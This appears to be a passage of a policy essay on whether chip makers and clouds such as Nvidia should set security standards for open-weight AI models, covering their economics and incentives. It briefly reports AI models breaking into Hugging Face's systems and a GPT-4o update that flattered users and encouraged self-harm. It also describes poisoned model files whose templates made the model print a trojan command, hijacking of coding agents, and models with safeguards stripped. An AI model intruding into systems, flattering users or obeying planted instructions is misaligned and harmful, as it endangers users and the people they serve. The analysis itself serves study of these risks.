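# Whether compute suppliers are suited to set security standards for open-weight AI models

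## Open-weight models, compute suppliers and the work of keeping models secure

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Running it takes computing power, so companies that sell AI chips, servers or rented computing time gain when more organisations run models for themselves. In 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia became a leading sponsor of security standards for open-weight models, notably through the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it announced in July. "Security" can mean keeping a bank's own model from leaking the bank's records, or keeping a stranger from using the same model to break into the bank. A company may do the first well and have little reason to do the second, so whether compute suppliers are suited to setting standards depends on which kind of security the standards cover.

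### What a release makes possible

A model uses many numerical parameters, called weights, to convert an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the model processes many examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights are files, which people can copy like any other file. Closed-model developers keep those files private and sell access through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), so customers see only the inputs and outputs.

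"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of the leading models called open source come without the training data or the training pipeline. Someone who downloads such a model can change it freely but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

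A 2024 report on widely available model weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes what changes once a developer releases them. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), shrink it or merge it with another model, all of which typically takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. They can also run it on hardware they choose, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending records to the developer. The developer can no longer see what users do or cut off their access. The same changes create both benefits and risks. The privacy that protects a hospital's patients can also hide criminal use, and fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or remove its refusals.

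A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but according to NTIA, the release "cannot feasibly be reversed". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. Removing a model from such a site makes it harder to find but does not affect the copies people already have. Some releases do not depend on a site. The French developer Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol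 that no single party controls.

The largest open-weight models do not fit on a laptop. NTIA expected large and heavily used models to run more often in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal orders, and Tse and colleagues likewise attribute the risk of misuse of the largest models mainly to well-resourced actors. The companies that sell or rent the hardware for these models might therefore have some control over misuse that the developer has given up. That control is partial, because a well-equipped group can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for others to run.

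### Who the compute suppliers are

Chip designers and server makers are two of the four kinds of business that sell the computing power models need. Chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel in the United States and Huawei in China, design the processors and much of the software for programming them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that Nvidia often reaches its final customers through server makers and other distributors, so a chip designer may have no direct dealings with the organisation that runs a model on its chips.

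Cloud providers rent out computing time, so their customers have accounts and bills. Specialist clouds, or "neoclouds", concentrate on AI work. Network World's *Neoclouds gain momentum in a supply-constrained world* (2026) lists start-ups such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, alongside former cryptocurrency miners such as IREN and TeraWulf. The large clouds, or "hyperscalers", include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI regulation should require companies that provide computing power at scale to secure their infrastructure, keep records of computing use, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. The paper focuses on developers of the most advanced models, and its argument applies to a downloaded model only when someone runs it on rented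 machines.

Several suppliers also develop models. Nvidia had released more than 500 models on Hugging Face by September 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 1 December it announced an open family, Nemotron 4, whose first model is due in early 2027. Huawei trains its own Pangu models, and AMD has published some small ones. Among the large clouds, Google, Amazon and Microsoft train models too, and Alibaba both releases open-weight models and rents out the machines to run them. Heim and colleagues point to close partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which give those clouds a stake in closed models. Server makers and specialist clouds mostly sell capacity for other people's models.

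In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy the platform for $12.93 billion. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The purchase would leave one company designing chips, publishing models and owning a site where millions of developers get theirs. Claims about "compute suppliers" in general therefore deserve some suspicion, because what is true of Nvidia may be false of Dell or CoreWeave.

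### Five security tasks

Keeping open-weight models secure consists of five tasks. Some mainly protect the organisation that runs a model (user security). Others protect people from harm caused by someone else's use of a model (third-party security).

| Task | Question | Mainly protects | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Is this the file the publisher released, and is it free of malware? | User | Publisher, hosting platform, user |
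| Secure deployment | Can an attacker reach the model, its data or its tools? | User | User, cloud, makers of the serving software |
| Safeguards against misuse | Will the model help someone do harm? | Third parties | Developer, user, cloud |
| Decision to release | Should these weights be public at all, when, and to whom first? | Third parties | Developer |
| Response to incidents | Who finds the fault, warns people and repairs it? | Both | Everyone in the chain |

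The usual tool for file integrity is a digital signature, a code that the publisher computes from the files with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models. Its four authors work at Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer. Nvidia signs every model in its own catalogue this way, according to its technical documentation page *Model Signature Verification*.

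Keeping models secure protects the people who download them, as a case from November 2026 shows. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title counts downloads as victims, but downloading a file does not mean the computer was infected, and five malicious models in more than three million is a low rate. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, at the end of the model file. The attacker later changed the template that formats each prompt so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan. Signing would not have exposed the malware, because the attacker was the publisher and a valid signature from that account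 would have confirmed only that the file had arrived unaltered.

Secure deployment begins once the model file is on the machine. It covers who can reach the model, which records the model can read, how fast staff patch the software that serves it, and what its harness (the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent) allows it to do. Düzgün found a second campaign that aimed to hijack coding agents. A hijacked agent that can run any command on a company's network can do far more damage than one confined to a single folder, and the company itself suffers first. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations neglect this work, adopting open weights for lower costs, privacy and control without addressing the accompanying risks.

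Users of a model and everyone else can have conflicting interests in safeguards against misuse. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that screen prompts and answers. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter and, with some further training, undo the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, still considers add-on safeguards useful because they limit accidents, hinder unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into their products. They do little against a user who wants to remove them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that their safeguards have been removed. Hugging Face took down one model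 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. If someone downloads such a model to attack a hospital, the product works as advertised for that user, while the harm falls on the hospital, which was never a customer of anyone involved.

The decision to release comes before any of this and cannot be reversed, but a developer can release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model's abilities to cause harm. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access through an API, and it published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, though Z.AI co-wrote their framework and is in effect describing its own conduct. Such a delay again protects outsiders, who gain time to repair their systems before attackers have the weights.

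Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that only the developer has a say in this decision. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. They may have had good reason to think their models were safe, but outsiders had no way to check.

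Responding to incidents is harder for open weights than for closed ones, because a repair works only where users choose to install it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled the five malicious models Düzgün had reported, but one copy was still live on Ollama, another service for distributing models. The distributor responding to an incident may also be its victim. DW reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said two of its own AI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Because Hugging Face supplies so many organisations, a quick response to an intrusion there protects both its users and the people their systems serve.

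### Stewardship and five tests for a steward

Stewardship means lasting responsibility for the security of a shared resource, including responsibility for harm to people who do not use it. Released weights are a shared resource because thousands of organisations may build on the same files, and no one controls the copies. At present they have no agreed steward. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, considers model providers' responsibilities after the initial development phase a particularly complex question for open models. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to do harm.

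A company can pay for standards, and even write good ones, without being a steward in this sense. Five tests help to show whether a company is one.

1. **It knows the risks.** A steward has to learn how models fail and how people misuse them, early enough to do something about it. Developers lose much of this knowledge at release. A cloud keeps some of it: Heim and colleagues think that billing and basic technical data can probably reveal whether a customer is training a model or running one, but finer detail requires access to the customer's code and data.

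2. **It has means to act.** A hosting platform can take down a listing and a cloud can close an account. A chip designer whose product passed through two resellers may be able to do neither.

3. **It bears the cost of failure.** Harm to users tends to return to a supplier as lost sales. Harm to strangers returns only through liability, regulation or a damaged reputation, and where those are weak, third-party security rests on goodwill.

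4. **It covers the whole problem.** That means all five tasks, for users and third parties alike. A standard for signing and deployment could be excellent and still leave untouched the criminal who runs an authentic model on a well-secured server.

5. **Outsiders can correct it.** Because nobody can recall weights, a misjudgement about release is permanent, and an error in a standard can repeat it with every model that follows. Researchers, customers, courts or legislators need to be able to see such errors and force a change. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were careful by the standards of the time, but the company set the threshold and judged the result itself.

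A single organisation does not have to pass all five tests. Several can share the work, as long as someone does the parts that earn no money. The following sections apply the tests to compute suppliers, model developers and governments.

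## How compute suppliers make money from open-weight models

A compute supplier earns money from a free model when people run it on machines they have bought or rented, and keeps earning for as long as they run it. It earns nothing from the download itself. A supplier therefore has good reason to want open-weight models to be popular, and some reason to want them to be secure. The strength of its interest in security depends on who is harmed when security fails and how much of that harm affects the supplier.

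### From a free model to a chip sale

When a hospital pays a closed-model developer for each document it summarises, the price covers computing time and the developer's research, training costs and profit. With an open-weight model, the hospital pays only for computing time and people to maintain the system. Work that used to be too expensive, such as summarising every discharge letter, may then be worth doing, and hospitals that could not send records to an outside company can start using AI. All of this work is inference, which means running a finished model to produce an output. More inference leads to more chip orders once the existing chips are busy.

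The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* describes the same chain, in which free models lead to more inference, which requires more GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The article adds that "Nvidia has never hidden it".

Models and chips are complements, meaning that demand for one raises demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. A company that sells one complement gains when the other becomes cheap and interchangeable, because its customers have more left to spend on its product. Business writers call the strategy of making this happen commoditising the complement. The Daily Upside quotes the argument that when Nvidia takes away the cost of the model, its business customers "have more money for hardware".

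Customers who save money by using free models may not spend the savings on hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm budgets 100 for an AI service, with 60 going to the model developer and 40 to the compute supplier. A free model of equal quality then appears. If the firm spends its whole budget on running more AI, hardware spending rises from 40 to 100. If it does the same work as before and keeps the 60, hardware spending stays at 40. Free models therefore increase a chip seller's sales only to the extent that customers spend their savings on more computing.

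### Why many small customers suit Nvidia

For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was 74.8%, and its net income was $65.3 billion.

About $75 of every $100 that customers pay Nvidia is gross profit. A customer who could produce an equally good chip would keep much of that, which gives customers a reason to make their own. Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the customer needs ten thousand or a million of them, so it makes sense only for very large buyers, not for a hospital or a mid-sized bank. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips.

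Nvidia's sales depend heavily on large buyers. According to its filing for the quarter to October 2025, four direct customers accounted for 22%, 15%, 13% and 11% of revenue, or 61% in total. A year earlier, three customers accounted for 12% each. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the full fiscal year 2026 shows one direct customer at 22% and includes a warning that the concentration may continue. These figures don't reliably show who runs the chips, because Nvidia counts distributors and server manufacturers as direct customers, and one manufacturer may build machines for several clouds.

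The split of data-centre revenue by type of buyer is a better guide. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the latest results, puts sales to hyperscalers at $60.1 billion and sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises at $47.5 billion, the latter up 195% in a year. These figures imply that the second group's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% in autumn 2025 to 44% in autumn 2026. Nvidia's customer base is thus broadening, but the figures don't show how much of this comes from open-weight models, since AI clouds also rent machines to closed-model developers.

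Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and now writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, considers customer concentration the main financial reason for Nvidia's support of open models. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), he writes that Nvidia wants to avoid a market in which a few customers hold the power, develop their own chips and reduce its profits. The Daily Upside adds that when customers spend less on closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have less money to put into their own chips.

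The planned purchase of Hugging Face fits this aim. Huang said that more than 200,000 companies use the platform to find, adapt and deploy models. Most must be far too small to design a chip. The platform is to stay open to other makers' hardware, so Nvidia would have to win these customers on the merits of its products, though it would own the site where they choose their models.

### The $26 billion plan

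The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. It cites a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and interviews in which executives confirmed the plan to *WIRED*. The filing is weaker evidence than the interviews because its $26 billion is the total of Nvidia's multi-year commitments to rent capacity from cloud companies. Nvidia expected to use that capacity for research and its own cloud service, and the filing contains no separate budget for open models. The sum for open models is therefore best read as a statement of intent. By July 2026 the cloud commitments had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

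Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion is $5.2 billion a year. That would be a very large budget for most model developers, but Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the three months to April 2026. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would need about $7 billion in extra sales each year to recover the money. That is roughly 1.5% of its sales at the current rate, so the plan could pay for itself without changing the AI market very much.

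Some of Nvidia's spending on open-weight models would be worthwhile even if nobody downloaded them. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, told *WIRED* that the company builds them partly to stress-test its own systems, including storage and networking, and to learn what its next hardware needs. Interconnects, in an episode with Nvidia's head of applied deep learning research, Bryan Catanzaro, described the company's Nemotron models as serving both systems research and the wider ecosystem. According to The Decoder, Nvidia also optimises Nemotron for its own hardware, so developers who build on the models tend to stay with Nvidia.

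Lambert (2026) gives the most detailed analysis of the plan in *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. The title refers to his view that Nvidia wants other organisations to produce their own tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and produces, instead of buying them from Anthropic or OpenAI. He distinguishes between publishing only a model's weights and publishing the whole recipe, which also includes the training data and code. Weights usually go out of date, although many companies still rely on systems they built around Meta's old Llama 3. A company with the recipe can change parts of it and train a new model. Nvidia publishes the training code for Nemotron and as much of the data as it legally can. Every company that uses the recipe needs chips to train its model and more chips to run it.

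Lambert sees two possible outcomes. In the first, the recipe attracts enough model builders that the extra demand for chips is worth more than Nvidia spends on Nemotron. In the second, open models do many specialised jobs, such as handling repetitive tasks with a company's private data on its own machines, while closed models still do the most valuable work in areas like software engineering and drug discovery. He thinks the second is more likely because turning a raw model into a capable agent is becoming harder and more secretive, fewer developers now release the base models that others would build on, and some are trying out licences that claim a share of users' revenue. He expects open-model development to become more dependent on Nvidia's money, and he thinks the strategy has only a few years to become profitable.

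By November he had found a problem with the first step in the chain. A free model makes AI cheap only if the companies that host it compete on price, and they hardly do because chips are so scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity that smaller hosting firms struggled to get any. If a host can charge far more than it costs to run an open model, customers save less, and less of the expected extra demand reaches the chip maker.

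Lambert wrote that essay just after Huang had resigned, and he expected the funding for open models to dry up. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and announced Nemotron 4 eight days later, so the programme continues for now. Still, his worry shows how much the programme may depend on one executive's enthusiasm. Commercial incentives alone have produced few such programmes elsewhere. Lambert observed in an earlier *Interconnects* essay that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models. Nvidia has one, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how much it is worth.

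### Why Nvidia also needs closed models

Closed-model developers use the same chips. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Huang telling investors that "compute is revenues", because a company cannot generate tokens without computing power and cannot grow without tokens. This applies to OpenAI as much as to a hospital running a downloaded model. While chips are scarce, a new customer for open models may take chips that a closed-model developer would otherwise have bought, leaving Nvidia's sales that quarter unchanged. Nvidia would gain later, through bargaining power and a broader market once supply catches up.

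Nvidia has also tied some of its own money to the success of closed models. It owns shares in AI model makers that buy its products. According to Jon Peddie Research, it agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio. The campus will have about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and, with limited exceptions, will contain only Nvidia hardware, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. That maximum of $105 billion is four times the sum reported for open models, though the first guarantees should take effect only in fiscal 2029.

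The two commitments could conflict. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that if open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity and OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins come under pressure. If OpenAI's income fell far enough, Nvidia could end up paying for a campus that was empty partly because of its own support for free models. Nvidia probably gains most if open models are good enough to create many new customers and the companies selling closed models still earn enough to pay their bills.

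Suppliers' revenue also depends on how efficiently models use computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open-weight model that needed much less computing power than investors had expected, and technology shares fell sharply on fears that better models would need fewer chips. Nvidia also promises large efficiency gains with each generation, and said that its Rubin platform would cut the cost of producing a token by up to a factor of ten. If the cost falls by that much, customers will have to use ten times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

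So far, usage has grown faster than costs have fallen. Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, three months before the DeepSeek shock, and had more than tripled two years later. Larger models, new uses such as coding agents and heavy investment by the hyperscalers contributed, so the growth does not prove that cheap open models raise demand, but it makes it hard to argue that they have reduced demand. This trend could still reverse once most of the useful work has been automated or buyers run short of money.

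Finally, an open-weight model can run on a competitor's chips. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, after an earlier attempt failed because of unstable performance and immature software. Other reports suggest that DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips. A free model that runs best on Huawei's hardware is a complement to Huawei's products, and Nvidia loses every customer who adopts the model on that hardware.

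### How other suppliers' interests differ

Like Nvidia, AMD and Intel benefit when customers run more inference, but they are at a disadvantage because much existing AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Open weights help them because their engineers can adapt a model to their own chips without the developer's permission. Their disadvantage in software also means they have more to gain than Nvidia from security standards that work on any hardware, and more to lose from a standard that implicitly depends on Nvidia's features.

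Huawei's commercial interest is mainly in China. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $8.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 to $3.0 billion a year later, and its outlook for the final quarter of fiscal 2027 assumed no data-centre computing sales there, according to secwatch.observer. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore increase demand for Huawei chips in China and for Nvidia chips in the United States. Nvidia has little commercial reason to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, even if officials in Washington disapprove of them.

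Hyperscalers earn money from open and closed models through different parts of their business. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and rents out both its own chips and Nvidia's. Microsoft and Amazon rent machines to anyone, but their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic also give them a stake in closed models. In December 2026, Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, which Lambert (2026) discussed alongside other American open-weight models in *Podcast #21*. Amazon can serve customers either Ergo or Anthropic's Claude from its own cloud, so it has less at stake than Nvidia or Anthropic in whether open or closed models win.

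| Supplier | How it gains when open-weight models spread | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More buyers, most of them too small to design chips | Demand from closed-model developers; the guarantees for OpenAI's campus |
| AMD and Intel | Engineers can adapt the models to chips other than Nvidia's | Much AI software assumes Nvidia's platform |
| Huawei | Chinese models create work for its chips at home | Some of those developers still use Nvidia chips |
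| Google | More customers for its cloud and its own chips | Income from Gemini |
| Microsoft | More cloud customers | Partnership with OpenAI |
| Amazon | More customers for its cloud and its own chips | Partnership with Anthropic |
| Server makers and specialist clouds | More machines sold or rented out | Closed-model developers pay for the same machines |

Axios argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, with hardware sellers in favour and sellers of closed models more sceptical. The prediction is rough. Axios reports that Google and OpenAI both signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026, although The Next Web lists them among the companies that did not sign. Both outlets report that Anthropic did not sign.

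### When a security measure pays

A simple model helps to separate the security measures that suppliers will adopt for their own benefit from those they will not. Suppose that a supplier adopts a measure when

S + λH > C

Here S is the extra sales that the measure brings in, and C is what it costs, including any sales the supplier loses. H is the harm to other people that the measure prevents. λ (lambda) is the internalised share, the fraction of that harm that would come back to the supplier as a cost without the measure. It ranges from zero, where the supplier can ignore harm to others, to 100%, where it treats their losses as its own.

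The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. The first measure is a safe file format for model weights, which makes it harder to hide a program that runs when someone opens the file. It costs 10 to develop, brings in 40 in sales because nervous companies become willing to run downloaded models, and prevents 20 in harm to others. Even if the supplier gives no weight to that harm (a λ of zero), it gains 30, so it will adopt the format without pressure from a regulator.

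The second measure is to withhold a dangerous model. It brings in no sales and costs the supplier 50, because it loses customers who would have bought hardware to run the model. It prevents 200 of harm to people whom criminals would have attacked with the model's help. The supplier adopts the measure only if 200λ is greater than 50, so λ must exceed 25%.

| Supplier's net gain when λ is | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
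|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | 30 | 32 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Withholding a dangerous model | −50 | −30 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

When harm to others is counted in full, as in the last column, withholding the model is three times as valuable as adopting the file format. Yet a supplier with a λ of 10% adopts the format and releases the model. In general, a supplier adopts a measure when λ is above (C − S) / H. Measures that protect users tend to have a large S, so this threshold is often below zero. Measures that protect third parties often have no S.

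Real cases differ from these examples in ways that change the threshold. A company cares more about profit than sales, and if only 75 of every 100 in lost sales would have been profit, withholding the model costs 37.5 and the threshold drops to about 19%. Competition raises the threshold. If a rival is about to release a similar model and half of the harm will happen anyway, H falls to 100 and λ has to exceed 50%. One of the better reasons to have an industry standard is that it could bind the rival too and bring the threshold back down.

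Suppliers also face different costs for the same measure. Nvidia can withhold a Nemotron model but has no direct say over what DeepSeek publishes, so in most cases it can only choose whether to support a standard that would make developers hold dangerous models back. Such a standard might cost Amazon little, because customers could switch to a closed model on the same cloud. Closed-model developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI might even profit from a rule that keeps a rival's free model off the market, in which case their S would be positive. The reasoning that leads us to expect too little caution from chip makers therefore also suggests that closed-model developers will sometimes ask for too much.

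### What raises the internalised share

Liability is the most direct way to raise λ, because a court that awards damages makes the supplier pay for a stranger's loss. The effect depends on how often victims can win. If one victim in twenty recovered the full loss from a supplier, liability alone would put λ at about 5%, well short of the 25% in the example. Several parties usually stand between the chip designer and the victim: the attacker, whoever removed the model's safeguards, the developer, the hosting site, the cloud and perhaps a reseller. A cloud with a contract and usage records is easier to sue than a company that sold a chip to a distributor three years earlier, so λ is probably higher for clouds than for chip designers.

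Regulation can take away a supplier's market as well as impose fines. Lambert thinks a major hack involving a popular Chinese open-weight model will happen eventually, and he fears that legislators might respond with badly designed restrictions on open models in general. A supplier that shares this fear has a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose that an attack causing 200 of harm has a 10% chance of leading to restrictions that would cost the supplier 300. The supplier's expected loss is 30, so λ is 30/200, or 15%.

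This incentive is strongest for a company with a large market share, because it would lose the most from a ban. A small chip maker can leave prevention to others and still benefit. Nvidia has a large share, but it would recover some of the lost sales, because some customers who lost access to open models would pay for closed ones that also run on Nvidia chips. A supplier can also protect itself without preventing the harm. Lobbying that halved the chance of restrictions would also halve λ in the example, to 7.5%, without helping the victims of the attack.

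Lost trust hurts a supplier quickly when the victims are its customers. A bank that finds malware in a downloaded model may stop using open models, cancel its order for servers and tell other banks. When the victims are strangers, the supplier suffers only if the public connects its name with the attack. Few people who read that criminals had used a modified model to shut down a hospital would ask who made the chips. If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, it would own the site that distributes the models, including the thousands that have had their safeguards removed, and journalists would have an obvious company to question. Nvidia's λ would rise for harm that passes through the platform. An attacker who got the same weights from another site and ran them on Nvidia chips would still do the company very little harm.

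## The case for letting compute suppliers lead

Supporters of Nvidia's role think that a company whose hardware runs everyone's models is well placed to sponsor security standards for them. They mostly argue that open-weight models make AI safer, that governments should not restrict these models, and that industry should build the tools to secure them. Few make a general claim about compute suppliers. The case for supplier leadership combines the supporters' arguments with what Nvidia's executives say about their business.

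### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations set out much of this view in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with leading the letter, while Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, names Nvidia and Microsoft. A week before the letter, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials in Washington were considering a crackdown on Chinese AI.

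The signers compare open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, whose successors now support most of the internet. They argue that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition at every level from chips to applications, and leave customers in control of their data. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure whose faults outsiders cannot detect.

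The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that developers lose control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

The signers ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want narrow legal remedies against companies that unlawfully copy closed models, instead of broad limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Several signers sell computing power, so they could profit directly from the first request. The signers do not ask for a binding security standard, or for compute suppliers to write one.

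The signers also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is tolerable for software that a vendor can patch, but released weights cannot be recalled, so evidence of harm would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

Huang took the case to Congress four days later. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying "we need open weight for security" after meeting two senators. One of them, Mark Warner, called the argument compelling, but the reason he gave for accepting open models was that he doubted anyone could now reverse their spread.

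Huang's position on regulation has since become less clear. In September he said that no new laws were needed. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*, he told House members in a private session on 1 December that Americans should have access to open and closed models that had undergone rigorous evaluation, carried appropriate safeguards and met national security requirements. That goes further than the letter, but the reported remarks don't specify who would evaluate the models.

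### How the list of signatories grew

Only a few of the first 25 signers were compute suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft and IBM. The others included investors, software companies, model developers and open-source foundations. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out some double counting, because the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed alongside a lobbying group they had helped to found.

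Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the day of publication, including OpenAI. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and the specialist clouds CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, but not Oracle, Supermicro or Anthropic. Reports about Google and OpenAI probably conflict because both companies signed after the first list appeared.

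The later signatures show that support for open weights extends well beyond companies that sell hardware. But they are weak evidence of who would make a good steward, because the letter doesn't commit its signers to anything.

### Five arguments

The arguments for supplier leadership are separate, so one can fail without damaging the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Companies hold back from AI they do not trust. Good standards increase trust. Wider use sells hardware. | Suppliers will invest in security out of self-interest. |
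| Neutrality | A developer may write rules that favour its own model. A supplier profits whichever model wins. | Suppliers can write fairer rules. |
| Reach | Most models run on a few suppliers' products. Security built into those products reaches all of these models. | Suppliers' standards will protect more users than any one developer's. |
| Funding | Each user of a shared tool would rather let others pay for it. A large supplier gains enough to pay alone. | Suppliers will fund tools that nobody else would. |
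| Inspection | Outsiders find flaws that developers miss. Open weights let outsiders look. Suppliers support open weights. | Supplier-led standards will bring more flaws to light. |

### Customers buy more when they trust AI

The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* describes job listings from summer 2026 for engineers who would test AI agents before deployment and build tools to repair software. The article gives a commercial reason for the new team. A company will let an agent read and act on its records only if it trusts the agent, so once agents are capable enough, a lack of trust holds back sales.

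This works only if buyers can recognise good security and will pay for it, and some evidence suggests other things matter more to them. In a joint report with another House committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. It also found that these models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor, as the report's main examples.

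These companies may have checked the models carefully and judged the risk small. But if buyers cannot tell a secure model from an insecure one, better security will not sell many chips. A good test would compare spending by similar companies before and after some of their suppliers adopted a security standard.

Even if the premise is true, it supports letting compute suppliers set standards only for user security, because customers' trust increases a supplier's sales but doesn't make the supplier bear any of the harm to third parties.

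### A supplier profits whichever model wins

If OpenAI wrote the standard for open-weight models, its competitors might suspect that it had chosen tests its own models would pass. Nvidia has less reason to favor its own models, because it also sells chips to those competitors. Huang said in July that great AI from anywhere leads to more use, which means selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). An Nvidia executive told Big Technology that the company was "not going for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because enough other model builders were already trying.

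The argument depends on the supplier being neutral. Server makers and specialist clouds come closest to this. Nvidia is less neutral because it has its own Nemotron models and competes with Huawei. Outsiders could test Nvidia's neutrality by checking whether its standards contain requirements that Nemotron meets more easily than other models, or that work only on Nvidia hardware. They could also look at how its competitors act. Intel is among the inaugural partners in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, but AMD is not, although it signed the open letter.

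A supplier can be neutral between models and still benefit when people use more AI. Nvidia may not care whether a customer chooses Kimi or GPT, but it loses sales if a standard keeps a popular model off the market and customers run less AI as a result. Neutrality between models therefore helps a supplier set fair rules for signing files or reporting faults. It is no reason to trust the supplier's judgement on whether to release a dangerous model, the decision that matters most to third parties.

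### Suppliers' products sit beneath most models

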